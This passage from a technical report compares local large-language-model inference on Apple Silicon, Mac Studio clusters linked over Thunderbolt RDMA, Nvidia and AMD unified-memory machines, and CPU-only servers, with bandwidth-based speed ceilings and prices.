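In a newer comparison, Yemets and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they ran an 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on an M3 Ultra. At 4 bits, MLX decoded at 247 tokens per second and llama.cpp at 232, while llama.cpp was 12% faster in prefill. On the older M2 Pro, llama.cpp was faster in both stages and about twice as fast in prefill. Mac owners therefore lose little by using either one, and a restriction would have to cover both.

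### Nvidia optimizations on Apple chips

Researchers develop most techniques for speeding up inference on Nvidia server GPUs, which handle many users at once, while a Mac usually serves one person. Yemets and colleagues, most of whom work at the Ukrainian software company MacPaw, tested whether these techniques still help on a Mac. Their main tests used an M2, an M2 Pro, an M3 Ultra and an M4 Pro, with an RTX 4090, Nvidia's previous top gaming card, for comparison where possible.

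| Technique | Speed on Apple chips | Speed on the RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding less useful KV cache entries | up to 1.75× | 1.02× at best |
| Speculative decoding, six methods | slower overall in every main test | 0.57× to 0.78× in a separate test |
| Splitting the KV cache into parts that the GPU reads in parallel | 1.20× on the M4 Pro, 0.97× on the M2, at 16,000 tokens | 1.22× to 1.55× for this step alone |
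| Simpler selection of experts in mixture-of-experts models | 1.03× to 1.12× | no valid comparison |
| Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights in llama.cpp | 1.64× on the M2 Pro, 1.20× on the M3 Ultra | 1.38× |

Speculative decoding can in principle exceed the decode ceiling, but on the M2 Pro and M3 Ultra, all six methods reduced decode speed with a 4-bit model, by 9% to 70%. Earlier papers report speedups of two to six times on Nvidia hardware. One method produced about 3.6 tokens per round on the M3 Ultra, but speed fell from 157 to 60 tokens per second, so each round must have taken about nine times as long as generating one token normally.

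Part of the reason is that MLX is slow at checking several drafted tokens together. For a typical 4-bit matrix, processing eight tokens took about five times as long as processing one. On the RTX 4090, it took only 5% to 12% longer. The researchers wrote a better routine, which took one speculative setup from no speedup to a 13% speedup. This suggests that at least some of the problem is in Apple's software rather than its chips.

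The test conditions were also unfavorable. Prompts averaged 1,776 tokens and answers only about 60, so there was little decoding to speed up, and the main model had only 4 billion parameters. In separate runs on an M3 Pro with 16-bit weights, the best method made the whole task 15.5% faster. None of the machines had an M5, whose matrix units might make checking drafts faster. The study also did not measure whether discarding cache entries made the answers worse, so the 1.75× result may have come with lower answer quality.

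A simpler improvement was to keep the KV cache between turns of a conversation, so the model has to process only the new message. By the ninth turn, this cut the total time by 57%. Quality doesn't drop, because the model still uses the whole conversation.

The study also compared the M3 Ultra with a discrete GPU, the RTX 4090. Running the same small model at 4 bits in llama.cpp, the RTX 4090 decoded 469 tokens per second, twice as many as the M3 Ultra. In prefill with 8-bit weights, it was 3.6 times as fast, at 13,308 tokens per second against 3,680. The M3 Ultra's slower arithmetic explains most of the prefill gap, and Apple addressed this weakness in its next large chip.

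### The M5 Ultra

Apple put the M5 Ultra in the Mac Studio in September 2026. The chip has 80 GPU cores, each with a matrix unit, and can have up to 512 GB of memory. Apple had withdrawn the 512 GB option from the chip's predecessor during that year's memory shortage.

Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) compares the M5 Ultra with the M3 Ultra in Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory. It tests two dense models, Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters at 16 bits) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion at 8 bits), with prompts of 8,192 and 65,536 tokens. The M5 Ultra produced the first token up to 4.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra and decoded 1.6 times as fast.

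The ratio of the bandwidths, 1,200 to 819 GB/s, is only 1.47. The M3 Ultra may have used a smaller share of its bandwidth. Even on the newer chip, memory bandwidth makes these models slow to run at home. Qwen's weights take up 54 GB at 16 bits, which limits decoding to about 22 tokens per second, and Mistral's take up 128 GB, which limits it to about 9. Quantizing either model to 4.5 bits would raise its limit considerably.

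Apple measured peak power of about 300 watts for the M5 Ultra and 200 for the M3 Ultra, so either can run from an ordinary wall socket. Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, takes up 493 GB at 4 bits. That leaves too little room in 512 GB of memory for the rest of the work, so Apple ran it on several linked Macs.

Independent reviewers broadly agree that the M5 Ultra is fast. Lawton (2026), in *Mac Studio M5 Ultra vs M3 Ultra*, reported 114 tokens per second with a 125-billion-parameter model. This was almost certainly a mixture-of-experts model, because a dense model of that size could not exceed 17 tokens per second at 4.5 bits per weight. AppleInsider's *M5 Ultra Mac Studio's GPU keeps up with graphics cards* (2026) used early benchmarks to rank the GPU alongside cards such as Nvidia's RTX 5080, one step below the RTX 5090.

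In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) compared the 256 GB M5 Ultra with an M3 Ultra and a gaming PC with an RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 was faster because of its higher bandwidth, but Viticci preferred the Mac because it was smaller, cooler and quieter, and made a model running on it the default for two personal assistants. Viticci conceded that the same money would pay for several years of Anthropic's most expensive subscription.

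### Nvidia's and AMD's unified-memory machines

Nvidia and AMD have similar products. Nvidia, which a restriction on graphics cards would hit hardest, already sells the DGX Spark, a small desktop without a separate graphics card. Its GB10 chip joins an Arm CPU to a GPU of Nvidia's latest design. AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, code-named Strix Halo, combines a 16-core x86 CPU with a large built-in GPU. Both offer up to 128 GB of unified memory.

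The DGX Spark has fast arithmetic and fairly slow memory. In a test by LMSYS (2025), a research group that develops inference software, it processed the prompt at 2,053 tokens per second with gpt-oss-20b but decoded at only 49.7. Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* describes an experiment by EXO Labs, a company that makes software for linking computers. According to EXO Labs, the Spark performs about 100 trillion operations per second and reads 273 GB/s, while the M3 Ultra performs 26 trillion and reads 819 GB/s. EXO Labs linked the two machines, with the Spark handling prefill and the Mac handling decode, and got a 2.8-fold speedup.

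The M5 Ultra makes that combination less useful. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* quotes Apple's claim that the chip's peak AI computing speed is up to 4.3 times the M3 Ultra's. If that ratio applies to EXO Labs' figure, the M5 Ultra performs about 110 trillion operations per second, roughly the same as the Spark, with more than four times the Spark's bandwidth. Consistent with this estimate, Tom's Hardware's review found that the Mac outpaced the Spark. The magazine's November follow-up, *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio*, pointed out that real speeds can differ greatly from what the specifications suggest.

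An earlier test shows why. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* ran three 4-bit models in llama.cpp on an M4 Max, a GB10 machine and a Strix Halo machine. The M4 Max has 546 GB/s of bandwidth, about twice as much as either of the other machines.

| Model | M4 Max decode speed relative to GB10 | Relative to Strix Halo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B (dense) | 1.8× | 2.26× |
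| gpt-oss-120b (mixture of experts) | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| Qwen 3.6 35B (3B active) | about 1.25× | faster |

The M4 Max is nearly twice as fast as the GB10 on the dense model, but its lead is much smaller on the mixture-of-experts models. Reading 3 billion active parameters at 4.5 bits each takes the M4 Max about 3 milliseconds and the GB10 about 6. Every token also has overhead that does not depend on bandwidth, such as the time needed to start hundreds of separate GPU operations. If this overhead were 9 milliseconds on both machines, it would reduce a twofold lead to about 25%.

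Speeds in Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* fit this explanation. On an M4 Max, a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits decodes at 8 to 12 tokens per second, not far below its ceiling of about 14. gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, reaches 40 to 60 tokens per second, which is several times as fast as the dense model but well below its own ceiling of nearly 200.

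In prefill, the GB10 beat the M4 Max on all three models, and Strix Halo roughly matched it on Gemma. Tom's Hardware also measured the energy each machine needed to finish a task. The GB10 used less than the M4 Max even though it generated text more slowly, because it processed the prompt much faster. The M4 Max lacks the M5's matrix units.

### Long contexts

A long conversation or document slows both prefill and decode on a local machine. This constantly affects AI agents, because they fill the context with files, instructions and the results of earlier steps.

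How much the growing KV cache slows decode depends on the design of the model. Yemets and colleagues calculated the cache size for several small models using this rule:

cache size = 2 × bytes per number × numbers per key × tokens kept, added up over all layers with a cache

The 2 stands for the key and the value. In Qwen3-4B, all 36 layers keep every token, so the cache reaches 4.8 GB at about 32,000 tokens. That is twice the size of the model's 4-bit weights, and it lowers the decode ceiling to about a third. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers keep only the last 1,024 tokens, so the cache is 0.8 GB at the same length and the ceiling falls by about a quarter.

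Decoding also slows as the context grows. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) tested a 128 GB MacBook Pro with Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model, at 6 bits. Decoding speed fell from 23.6 tokens per second at 4,000 tokens of context to 14.9 at 32,000. Each token took 25 milliseconds longer, enough time to read another 15 GB at the chip's full bandwidth. That is probably more than the cache takes up, so some of the delay must come from the extra arithmetic of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones.

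The best figures for very long contexts come from users of the 256 GB M5 Ultra. One set is from the 194 GB run, which used a heavily quantized version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Others are for Hy4 Flash, from the Chinese company Tencent, in RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 80-core 256GB (oMLX oQ4h + MTP)* (2026), and for a version of Qwen3.8 Flash-Next in RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026). The last column shows how long the longest prompt would take to process at the reported prefill speed.

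| Model | Peak memory (GB) | Context (tokens) | Decode (tokens/s) | Prefill (tokens/s) | Wait for first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 194 | 1,000 to 195,000 | 114 down to 28 | about 2,000 | 98 seconds |
| Hy4 Flash (4-bit) | 131 | 32,000 to 200,000 | 52 to 56 | about 2,600 | 77 seconds |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next (6-bit) | 156 | 128,000 | 96.5 | about 4,100 | 31 seconds |

Even the slowest of these decode speeds is several times as fast as most people read. The wait for the first token is more of a nuisance, but it mostly happens once per document if the software keeps the cache. The tests probably overstate the machine's speed somewhat. All three models used multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the model drafts its own next tokens, and the test text was largely computer code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

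A discrete GPU with enough memory would process these prompts faster, but an RTX 5090 could not hold any of the three models. The 96 GB RTX Pro 6000 is also too small for them, although Hardware Corner describes it as the only single workstation card that could fully hold the larger models in its own tests. The alternative to a Mac is therefore several graphics cards or a data-center GPU.

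## Muse Spark Open: an 816-billion-parameter model on linked Macs

The largest open-weight models do not fit in the memory of any single Mac, but several Macs can share one model over cables. Meta advertised this use on October 15, 2026, when it released Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and long autonomous tasks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as the first model in its class to run on a desktop. That desktop is two Mac Studios, each with an M5 Ultra chip, 512 GB of memory and no discrete GPU. In tests Apple published the same day, four Mac Studios, also without discrete GPUs, generated more than 36 tokens per second.

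### Size and bytes per token

Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. At 16 bits each, the weights would take up 1,632 GB. Apple used NVFP4, an Nvidia format that gives each weight 4 bits and each group of 16 weights an 8-bit scale, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. That comes to 459 GB, but Apple puts the model's size at about 493 GB, an average of 4.83 bits. If the active weights have the same average, decode requires reading this much per token:

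42 billion × 4.83 ÷ 8 ≈ 25.4 GB

The true figure may be nearly twice as high. The extra 34 GB suggests that some weights have higher precision, probably those that every token uses. Developers often leave these shared weights at 16 bits because errors in them affect every token. *Muse Spark Open* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, or 1/32 of the experts' weights. For the model to have 816 billion parameters and use 42 billion per token, the experts must hold about 799 billion and the rest of the model about 17 billion. With the shared weights at 16 bits, the whole model would take up about 483 GB, which is much closer to Apple's figure. Each token would then require 34 GB of shared weights and 14 GB of experts, or 48 GB in total.

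### Pipeline and tensor division

Two linked Mac Studios behave only loosely like the single computer with a terabyte of unified memory that Meta describes. Each GPU reads its own Mac's memory at 1,200 GB/s, but data from the other Mac has to cross a Thunderbolt 5 cable. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, puts the cable's practical speed at 50 to 60 gigabits per second, or about 7 GB/s. The software therefore has to divide the model so that each Mac keeps its share of the weights in its own memory and only small intermediate results cross the cable.

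Pipeline division gives each Mac a block of consecutive layers, much as llama.cpp splits a model between a graphics card and a CPU. Two Macs exchange data only once per pass through the model, so even a slow connection is enough. But each Mac is idle while the other works, so pipeline division allows a larger model but doesn't speed up decode for a single user. A server with many users could keep both Macs busy by having them process different users' tokens at the same time.

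Tensor division gives each Mac a slice of every matrix, so all the Macs work on the same token at once. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers involves many sums of products, and several machines can share a sum. For example, to compute 2 × 3 + 1 × 4, one Mac can compute 2 × 3 and another 1 × 4, and adding the results gives 10. In a real layer, each Mac produces a long list of partial sums, and the Macs have to add their lists before any of them can continue. They usually do this twice per layer, once after the step that relates the token to earlier ones and once after the experts.

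Each Mac then reads only its own share of the active weights, so doubling the number of Macs halves the reading time. The exchanges add a second term:

time per token ≈ bytes per token ÷ (number of Macs × bandwidth) + exchanges × delay per exchange

Ignoring the second term gives the ceiling on decode speed. The table shows it for both estimates of the bytes read per token.

| Setup | Ceiling at 25.4 GB per token (tokens/s) | Ceiling at 48 GB per token (tokens/s) |
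|---|---|---|
| Two Macs, pipeline | 47 | 25 |
| Two Macs, tensor | 94 | 50 |
| Four Macs, tensor | 189 | 100 |

### Direct memory access over Thunderbolt 5

The delay in each exchange matters far more for decode than the speed of the cable. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 61 layers, so tensor division requires about 122 exchanges per token. Each exchange sends a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes, which takes only about 2 microseconds to cross the cable. But an ordinary connection between two Macs has a delay of about 300 microseconds before the data starts to move, according to Geerling. Over 122 exchanges, the delay adds up to 37 milliseconds, which would limit the model to 27 tokens per second even if reading the weights took no time.

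Most of this delay comes from software. On an ordinary connection, the sender's operating system copies the data, splits it into packets and passes them to the network hardware, and the receiver's operating system reverses the process. Remote direct memory access (RDMA), which data centers have long used to connect servers, skips most of these steps and moves data straight from one machine's memory into another's. Apple added it to Thunderbolt 5 with macOS 26.2 in late 2025, and Geerling reports that the delay fell below 50 microseconds. At that delay, the 122 exchanges take about 6 milliseconds in total.

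Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*, a video for developers, explains how to wire the machines. In a mesh, every Mac has a cable to every other, so each list crosses only one cable. Four Macs need six cables. In a ring, each Mac connects only to its two neighbors, which uses fewer ports but lengthens the delay because some data has to pass through the Macs in between. On a mesh, Apple's communication library, JACCL, sends small messages directly and large ones around a ring.

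Messages are large mainly during prefill, when each exchange carries the lists for thousands of tokens at once. The delay then hardly matters, and the Macs can share the arithmetic. Voorhees (2026) notes in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* that with very long prompts, dividing a model across Macs produced the first token up to 1.8 times as fast.

### Why the cluster falls short of its ceiling

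KMUG, a Korean Apple news site, reports in *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026) that the four-Mac cluster ran at 36.73 tokens per second with 8,192 tokens of context. That is 19% of the ceiling if each token requires reading 25.4 GB, or 37% if it requires 48 GB.

At that speed, each token takes 27 milliseconds, of which reading the weights accounts for 5 to 10, depending on the estimate. A demonstration in Apple's video suggests how much time the exchanges between Macs add. Four M3 Ultra Macs ran Qwen 3.6, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, nearly three times as fast as one. At 16 bits, a single M3 Ultra needs at least 66 milliseconds per token to read the weights. Four could read them in 16.5, but a threefold speedup implies about 22 milliseconds per token, so exchanges and other fixed overhead added 5 or 6. Similar overhead for Muse Spark Open would still leave 11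 to 17 milliseconds unexplained.

Some of the remaining time is probably the fixed overhead that also keeps mixture-of-experts models well below their ceilings on a single Mac. Dividing each matrix among four Macs shortens each GPU operation but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Each exchange between Macs also requires a handover, because a Mac calculates on the GPU but communicates through the CPU. Apple says in its video that a setting that speeds up this handover is critical.

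These fixed delays limit how much more hardware can help. If they stayed the same and reading the weights took no time, the cluster would still generate only about 45 to 60 tokens per second. By the same reasoning, the two-Mac setup that Meta advertises should reach at most about 31 tokens per second with tensor division. That is fast enough for conversation, though 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take nearly three minutes.

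### Kimi K2 Thinking on four M3 Ultras

Ten months earlier, Apple had demonstrated a similar cluster by lending reviewers four M3 Ultra Mac Studios, two with 512 GB of memory and two with 256 GB. The reviewers published their results on December 18, 2025. Geerling ran Kimi K2 Thinking at around 30 tokens per second. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, reported about 25 tokens per second on the same configuration. The first token took about 2 seconds, and power peaked below 450 watts. Weinbach priced the four machines at $39,596.

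Both reviewers used Exo, clustering software from EXO Labs that had just added support for RDMA. Without RDMA, Weinbach's speed fell to 5 tokens per second. That added 160 milliseconds per token, or about 1.3 milliseconds for each of the 122 exchanges. Geerling's figure of 300 microseconds accounts for only part of this, perhaps because adding up lists from four Macs takes several messages.

Geerling also compared Exo with llama.cpp, which spread the layers across the machines and could not use RDMA. On Qwen3 235B, Exo sped up with each added Mac and reached 32 tokens per second on four, while llama.cpp slowed down.

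Kimi K2 Thinking has 32 billion active parameters and takes up a little over 600 GB, so each token requires reading about 19 GB by the simpler of the two estimates. That limits four M3 Ultras to about 170 tokens per second. Geerling's cluster reached 18% of that limit, almost the same share as the M5 Ultra cluster. The newer machines are faster mainly because of their higher memory bandwidth. The comparison is rough because the models and software differ, but it gives little sign that linking Macs became more efficient.

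Reliability was a bigger problem than speed. In Geerling's tests with prerelease software, RDMA sometimes worked very well and sometimes failed, forcing the whole cluster to restart. When Geerling ran a standard supercomputing benchmark over Thunderbolt without RDMA, both Macs crashed within about a minute. The cabling was also awkward, because Thunderbolt plugs do not lock in place and Geerling knew of no Thunderbolt 5 switch that could connect the Macs through a central box. Every Mac therefore needed a cable to every other, at $70 each for Apple's own, and nobody had yet shown Geerling a cluster of more than four. Installing a macOS update meant clicking through menus on each machine.

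Geerling had to start each Mac in recovery mode and type a command to turn on RDMA, but Apple's later video shows a switch for it in the settings. A single command then starts a model on all the machines. UMFT's *Project Report* (2026), from the medical university in Timișoara, Romania, describes a stable four-Mac cluster that runs Exo. The university used Ethernet to coordinate the machines and kept the Thunderbolt cables for the model's data.

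### What the 2026 setup costs

The 512 GB M5 Ultra went on sale on October 28, 2026, at $22,299, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026). TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* reports that Meta's setup guide also allows buyers to use four Macs with 256 GB each instead. Two 256 GB Macs cost less than one 512 GB machine, as Pandey (2026) points out in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*. Notebookcheck lists a cheaper M5 Ultra with 64 GPU cores instead of 80, which Apple also sells with 256 GB. The table gives US prices before tax, with 1 TB of storage in each Mac.

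| Setup | Total memory | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Two 512 GB Macs, 80 GPU cores each | 1,024 GB | $44,598 |
| Four 256 GB Macs, 80 GPU cores each | 1,024 GB | $43,196 |
| Four 256 GB Macs, 64 GPU cores each | 1,024 GB | $37,996 |
| Four 512 GB Macs, 80 GPU cores each | 2,048 GB | $89,196 |

The second option is the best value for this model. It costs $1,402 less than the first, or about $1,050 less after paying for the extra cables, and has twice the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Each Mac holds about 123 GB of weights, which leaves room for a large KV cache. Two 256 GB Macs would not be enough, because the weights would take 247 GB on each.

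Nvidia's closest equivalent, the DGX Station, costs about twice as much, at almost $91,100 according to TechRadar. It is a desktop with 748 GB of memory and one of Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Holding the weights on ordinary workstation cards would take at least six cards with 96 GB each.

Many companies, universities and research groups could spend $40,000 to run a model, though few people would do so at home. The machines are ordinary retail products, and the University of Michigan's campus store, for example, lists a 256 GB version with extra storage at $11,219 (U-M Tech Shop's *Mac Studio, 2026, Apple M5 Ultra, 4TB SSD, 256GB RAM, 80-Core GPU*). Four M5 Ultras would draw at most about 1,200 watts, less than many electric kettles, so they need no special wiring or cooling. Delivery takes longer than usual, and in early November Apple quoted three to four weeks or more for the 512 GB model.

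Saving money is a poor reason to buy a cluster. If the $43,196 setup ran nonstop for four years at 36.73 tokens per second, it would produce about 4.6 billion tokens, at a hardware cost of more than $9 per million. Serving several users at once would lower that cost. Weinbach concluded that paying a provider by the token was cheaper, and estimated that a server with Nvidia's B200 data-center GPUs would have at least 50 times the throughput of the 2025 cluster while using about 50 times the power. Weinbach saw more sense in linking Macs that a video studio or engineering team already owned for other work, or in buying a cluster to keep sensitive data in-house. Avoiding a provider's monitoring or restrictions would be a similar reason to pay more.

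### Support from Meta and Apple

In 2023, a volunteer had to write llama.cpp before people could run Meta's leaked LLaMA on a MacBook. For Muse Spark Open, Meta worked with Apple before the release, and the necessary version of MLX came out the same day as the weights. The chief executives of both companies promoted the result. Meta also tested the model on practical tasks. Running only on the Macs, it fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an open-source iPhone app, and edited footage in the video program DaVinci Resolve.

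Apple has built much of what a cluster needs into its own products, including RDMA in macOS and tensor division in MLX LM, where it is the default for linked Macs. The software can also fine-tune models, or train them further on new data. In Apple's demonstration, four M3 Ultras processed about 600 training tokens per second with a 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 180 on one. LocalAI's *MLX Distributed Inference* describes an open-source program that builds on this work and supports both ways of dividing a model, though its developers still label the feature experimental.

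Meta's license restricts some commercial uses, but anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face. Meta also lists llama.cpp among the supported software and says the model has optimizations for AMD and Intel chips, so it can also run on other computers besides Macs.

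## Large models on ordinary CPUs, from main memory and from disk

Each Mac in these clusters has a large GPU built into its main chip rather than on a separate graphics card. Most ordinary servers run websites, databases and accounting systems on their CPUs and have no GPU that could help with a language model. Nearly every large organization owns or rents some of these servers. If CPUs alone can run a very large model at a useful speed, local inference would remain possible even under a restriction on every kind of GPU.

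### DeepSeek-R1 on two server processors

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Later that month, Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, published a parts list for running it without a GPU. PC Gamer's *Today I learned I can run my very own DeepSeek R1 chatbot* describes the machine, which has two AMD EPYC server processors and 24 memory modules of 32 GB each. Before the 2026 shortage, the parts cost about $6,000, including $3,400 for the memory.

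Carrigan ran the full R1 model in llama.cpp, not one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers and released under similar names. At 8 bits per weight, it generated 6 to 8 tokens per second. DeepSeek had trained R1 largely in 8-bit numbers, so running it at this precision loses little quality. Hardware Corner's *How Fast Can You Run DeepSeek V3 LLM Model* reports 6 to 7 tokens per second on a similar machine running DeepSeek-V3, which has the same size and design as R1. The article gives the machine's price as $6,000 to $14,000, depending on where the buyer finds the parts, and its power use as about 400 watts.

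At 8.5 bits per weight, llama.cpp's usual 8-bit format, the weights take up 713 GB and just fit in the machine's 768 GB. The bandwidth comes from the number of memory channels, the separate connections that a processor can read at the same time. A desktop CPU typically has two, and each of these EPYC chips has twelve. With DDR5-4800, the slowest suitable memory, the total is:

24 channels × 8 bytes × 4.8 billion transfers per second ≈ 920 GB/s

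This is more than an M3 Ultra has. Each token requires reading about 39 GB, so decoding can run at no more than 23 tokens per second. Carrigan's machine reached about a third of that at best.

Other CPU-only runs also fell well short. ServeTheHome's *Running the Deepseek-R1 671B Model at FP16 Fidelity Alongside Virtualized Workloads*, an AMD-sponsored article, reports a run on two 192-core EPYC chips with 16-bit weights, which doubled the data read from memory for almost no gain in quality. LMSYS's *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel® Xeon® 6 CPU* (2025) gives Intel's own results for two 128-core Xeon processors with unusually fast memory.

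| Machine | Bits per weight | Rated bandwidth (GB/s) | Read per token (GB) | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrigan, two EPYCs | 8.5 | 920 | 39 | 23 | 6 to 8 |
| Hardware Corner, two EPYCs | 4.8 | 1,075 | 22 | 48 | 8 to 9 |
| ServeTheHome, two EPYC 9965s | 16 | over 1,000 | 74 | about 14 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Intel, two Xeon 6980Ps | 8 | 1,690 | 37 | 46 | 14.7 |

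Part of the shortfall comes from using two processors. Each has half of the memory attached and reaches the other half over a slower link. *HiNa-MoE* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 GB/s across this link on a two-processor Intel server, less than half the speed of each processor's own memory. Software that ignores the difference wastes much of the bandwidth. Intel found that one copy of llama.cpp ran more slowly on both processors than on one. Carrigan's build needed a change to the motherboard's memory settings, which Notebookcheck says doubled memory efficiency.

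Intel's engineers avoided most of the problem in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. They gave each group of cores a slice of every matrix, stored in the nearest memory, much as linked Macs divide a model. Exchanging partial results took only 3% of the total time. SGLang needed 68 milliseconds per token, compared with 172 for llama.cpp. Some of that lead comes from using both processors' memory for each token, since Intel ran a separate copy of llama.cpp on each processor.

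SGLang's routines for the experts read memory at 1,450 GB/s, or 85% of the rated speed. At that rate, reading the weights for one token would take about 26 milliseconds, so more than half of the 68 milliseconds must go to other work. Some of that is overhead from Python, which coordinates the calculation. Intel's early tests suggested that removing this overhead would make decoding about 10% faster.

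CTyun, China Telecom's cloud business, ran R1 at about 4.8 bits per weight on a single Xeon 6 and got nearly 10 tokens per second. Two copies on the same processor produced 14.7 tokens per second in total, so one copy had left some of the memory bandwidth unused.

At 7 tokens per second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take 12 minutes, and Intel's machine would need nearly 6 minutes. These speeds may suit someone who can wait, such as a user who leaves the model working overnight.

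### Why mixture-of-experts models made this practical

Servers had enough memory for a 671-billion-parameter model long before 2025. But if DeepSeek-R1 were a dense model, Carrigan's machine would have to read all 713 GB for every token and could generate at most 1.3 tokens per second. The actual limit is 18 times as high because only 37 billion parameters are active for each token. *High-Bandwidth AMD Server Build for Local LLM Inference*, an anonymous guide from 2026, reports speeds on a similar machine of about 10 tokens per second for DeepSeek's models and about 1 for a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

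Prefill gains less from this design. In DeepSeek-R1, each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so a 1,000-token prompt gives each expert about 31 tokens on average. Nearly every expert has work to do, and the processor has to read almost the whole model. At full bandwidth, that would take less than a second. The arithmetic takes much longer:

2 operations × 37 billion active parameters × 1,000 tokens = 74 trillion operations

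With an 8-bit model, Hardware Corner's machine processed prompts at only 24 tokens per second. That works out to less than 2 trillion operations per second, while Apple's M5 laptop exceeded 11 trillion in prefill. A 10,000-token document would take about seven minutes to process before the answer began, even if the speed held steady. Using a 4-bit model raised the prefill speed to only 35 to 40 tokens per second.

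llama.cpp was partly to blame, because it worked through the experts one after another. But the processors themselves also have a limit. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, estimate that current CPUs can perform about 50 operations for each byte they read. Beyond roughly 512 tokens of prompt, the experts use up all of the CPU's arithmetic capacity.

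### Matrix instructions: Intel AMX and Arm SME

Chip makers have responded by adding matrix hardware to the CPU. Older vector instructions work on one row of numbers at a time. AVX-512, the widest in common use on x86 chips, has 64-byte registers that each hold 32 numbers at 16 bits. Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) add eight larger registers, called tiles, to every core, each with 16 rows of 64 bytes.

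A single AMX instruction multiplies one tile by another and adds the result to a third. With 16-bit numbers, it does 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 multiplications and as many additions, while an AVX-512 instruction does 32 of each. The AMX instruction takes more clock cycles, but it uses each loaded number 16 times and is much faster on large matrices. Intel introduced AMX with its fourth-generation Xeon server chips, and *CoX-MoE* (2026) notes that it works on 8-bit integers and BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI.

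AMX helps much more when the software arranges the weights to suit its tiles. In *KTransformers*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3's expert layers on a 36-core Xeon whose theoretical peak with AMX is 73.7 trillion operations per second. PyTorch's standard routines reached 1.8 trillion with AVX-512 and 5.4 trillion with AMX. The researchers reached 21.3 trillion by rearranging the weights in advance and dividing the work to fit the chip's caches. This is still far below the roughly 364 trillion that *CoX-MoE* gives for Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation graphics card.

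With AMX, Intel's two-processor machine read a 1,024-token prompt in 1.9 seconds, compared with 24.5 seconds for llama.cpp. The AMX rate was about 540 tokens per second, or 40 trillion operations per second, without a GPU. At that rate, a 10,000-token document would take under 20 seconds. Prefill can therefore be fast on a CPU, though Intel's processors and 1.5 TB of fast memory cost far more than Carrigan's parts.

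AMX helps less with decode, where a single token fills only one of a tile's 16 rows. KTransformers, the software Chen and colleagues describe, switches to AVX-512 when an expert has four or fewer tokens to process. Yang and colleagues wrote routines that use AMX even for one token and read memory at up to 96% of its measured speed. Near that limit, faster arithmetic could not make the layers that use these routines much quicker, but most software does not yet read memory that fast. Intel's extension for PyTorch decoded 1.7 times as fast on average with the new routines as without them on the same hardware.

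Arm's version is the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). Yang and colleagues expect their method to work with SME too, but say it is not yet common in servers. The EPYC chips in the builds above lack such matrix instructions and rely on AVX-512. SGLang offers optimized CPU serving only on Xeons with AMX, where it supports the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, according to its documentation.

Yang and colleagues also tested the Xeon Max, a server CPU with the kind of stacked memory that data-center GPUs use. Two of these CPUs together reached a memory bandwidth of 853 GB/s, but each had only 64 GB of stacked memory, too little for the models in the study. A CPU with more of this memory would have much of a GPU's advantage in decode.

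### KTransformers: experts on the CPU, other layers on one GPU

The best-known KTransformers results depend on a graphics card (GPU) as well as a CPU, though they are often cited as proof that huge models run on CPUs. The GPU holds the parts of the model that every token uses, mainly the attention layers, which relate a token to earlier ones, and a shared expert in most layers. The other experts stay in main memory, where the CPU processes them. For DeepSeek-V3, that puts 17 billion parameters on the GPU and 654 billion in main memory.

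The weights in main memory stay there, as they do when llama.cpp splits a model, because the graphics card's slot is too slow to transfer them for every token. In Chen and colleagues' server, the slot carries at most 32 GB/s, while the two processors can read from memory at about 440 GB/s.

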